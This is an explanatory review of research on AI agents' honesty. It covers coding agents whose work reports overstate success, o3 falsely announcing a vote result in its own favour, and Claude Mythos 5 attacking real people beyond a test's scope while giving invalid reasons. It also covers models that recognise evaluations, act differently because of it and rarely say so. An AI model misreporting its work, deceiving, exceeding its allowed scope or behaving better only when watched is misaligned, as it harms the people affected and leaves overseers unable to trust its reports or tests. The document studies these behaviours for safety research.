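Agents may have sincerely repeated some false information that they had made up earlier. OpenAI's o3 often invented placeholder data when it couldn't find the real data, and saved it to memory. Tekofsky suspects that the note marking the data as invented was later lost when the agent compressed its memory. Deception is a more likely explanation for o3's report of a vote on whether it should remain leader. It announced a result in its own favour without checking, when 9 of the 13 votes were against it.

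Tekofsky calls Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent, partly because its seven emails were truthful. Seven is too few to support the comparison, since the Claude models often sent that many before they began inventing things. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are weak evidence about current ones.

### Work reports compared with logs

Coding agents are easier to check because their software records the files they open and the commands they run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, and compared 435 work reports with the records of the work that preceded them. The paper called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established, and found at least one such claim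 in 162 reports (37%).

That figure depends partly on how many claims a report makes. If each claim had a 5% chance of being unfaithful, a report with nine claims would have a 37% chance of containing at least one unfaithful claim. An agent could lower its rate by writing shorter reports, without becoming more accurate.

Yang and colleagues classified the errors using a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent said that its changes ensured the required database tables would exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's new routine discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment.

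This agent may well have believed its report. Agents' errors generally overstate their success, which looks self-serving. But some of this imbalance would appear even if agents erred equally in both directions, because the sample consists of claims that users challenged, and users rarely have a reason to challenge an agent that understates its success.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used the same collection to measure what reports leave out. Across 5,851 sessions, the final report mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Any summary leaves things out, so these figures don't show that agents hid anything. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) uses a test closer to what a reader needs. It compares the instructions people or systems would give after seeing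 only the report with those they would give after also seeing a fact it omitted.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared reports with the plans that agents had stated earlier. They sorted planned, executed and reported actions into six types, such as reading files and running commands, then measured how much of the report's sequence also appeared in the plan and in the log. Reports moved towards the plan as the work departed from it, though they did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. This could happen if an agent partly reconstructs its report from what it had meant to do. However, with only six types of action, quite different pieces of work can look alike.

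Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count false claims, but their judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed too many for them to draw a conclusion from its verdicts. Of 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, a person found 63 unsupported by the log, and the model accepted 37 of those 63. A newer model did much better in the study by Yang and colleagues. Their detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and a guide to common kinds of error, reached an average F1 score of 93% across faithful and unfaithful reports. Without the guide, the score was about 13 points lower.

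### Reasons that don't support the conclusion

Researchers were able to study an agent's reasons for harming real people after a security incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

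*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. In one example, it argued that the person maintaining a piece of software must be part of the exercise because its attack relied on an automated system responding to two posts, but Mythos 5 had written both posts itself. In another, it noted that a certain account wasn't on the list of forbidden targets, but an unrelated person's account wouldn't be on such a list anyway.

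The researchers also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm real people, and it often attacked in situations where it had answered yes. They found similar results in models from other developers.

This approach can cast doubt on a stated reason without revealing the agent's actual objective. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated, it should not have attacked where it said they were real. The contradiction is consistent with deception, but also with motivated reasoning like that of the workplace agents that argued away their doubts. It might even reflect confusion, because a direct question draws attention to possible victims and a long technical task may not.

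METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and one for deceptiveness. Researchers can use these grades to compare incidents in which no objective was planted, but the grader still has to judge what the agent knew.

### Models that suspect a test

Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a test. The usual worry is instead that a model will recognise a real test and behave better because of it. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

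The system card for Mythos 5.2, the report that Anthropic published with the model, tries to measure how often the model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considering it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

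The 43% figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This omission is cheema's main complaint about the card. The connection is also a judge's interpretation, and confirming it would take an intervention such as activation patching.

An earlier card comes closer to comparing what a model recognises with what it discloses. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. These disclosure rates don't measure lying, because a model may have no reason to mention tests if nobody asks about them. But if suspecting a test influences a model's choice, an explanation that omits the suspicion is incomplete, and these figures suggest that most explanations would omit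 it.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. Tests could therefore make models look safer than they are when the models suspect they are being tested.

Suppose the purchasing agent names commission as its reason in 90% of explanations when it suspects a test and 50% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, evaluators will measure a rate of 88%. If it suspects one in only 10% of ordinary purchases, the rate in use will be 54%. The evaluators would struggle to notice the difference, because only 40 of every 1,000 test cases would show how the agent behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and those 40 might be unusual in other ways.

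The size of the error depends on how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, which AISI's 96% figure doesn't measure. If suspicion were the only difference between tests and ordinary use, a model that was equally suspicious in both would explain itself in much the same way in both. Even then, no finite set of recognisable tests can rule out that a model behaves differently elsewhere. The 25 experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence.

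### How much the evidence can rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had failed to notice. Misalignment here means pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. One limitation the report listed was that models might suspect they were being tested more often than the company believed.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because of the limits of the models' abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

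These judgements are consistent, because a model can have the wrong objective and still be unable to cause a catastrophe. But they give little reason to trust the model's account of its objective, and they become less reassuring as models become more capable. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

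METR had given more weight to experience in use a few months earlier. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. The strength of this evidence depends on how many incidents people would have noticed.

It is hard to know whether a search of transcripts has found every serious incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that identified three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, in which the company later found a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

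The wider search found all four known incidents, which would happen only 6% of the time if it had a 50% chance of catching each one. This is somewhat reassuring, but the calculation assumes that unknown incidents are as easy to find as known ones, and all four known incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner. AISI treats its own counts of cheating during tests as lower bounds because its methods may miss some cases.

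False reasons are probably harder to count than break-ins. Anthropic could start by searching for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, but a false reason for buying from Alder leaves no comparable sign. The firm would have to test whether the agent would still have chosen Alder without the commission.
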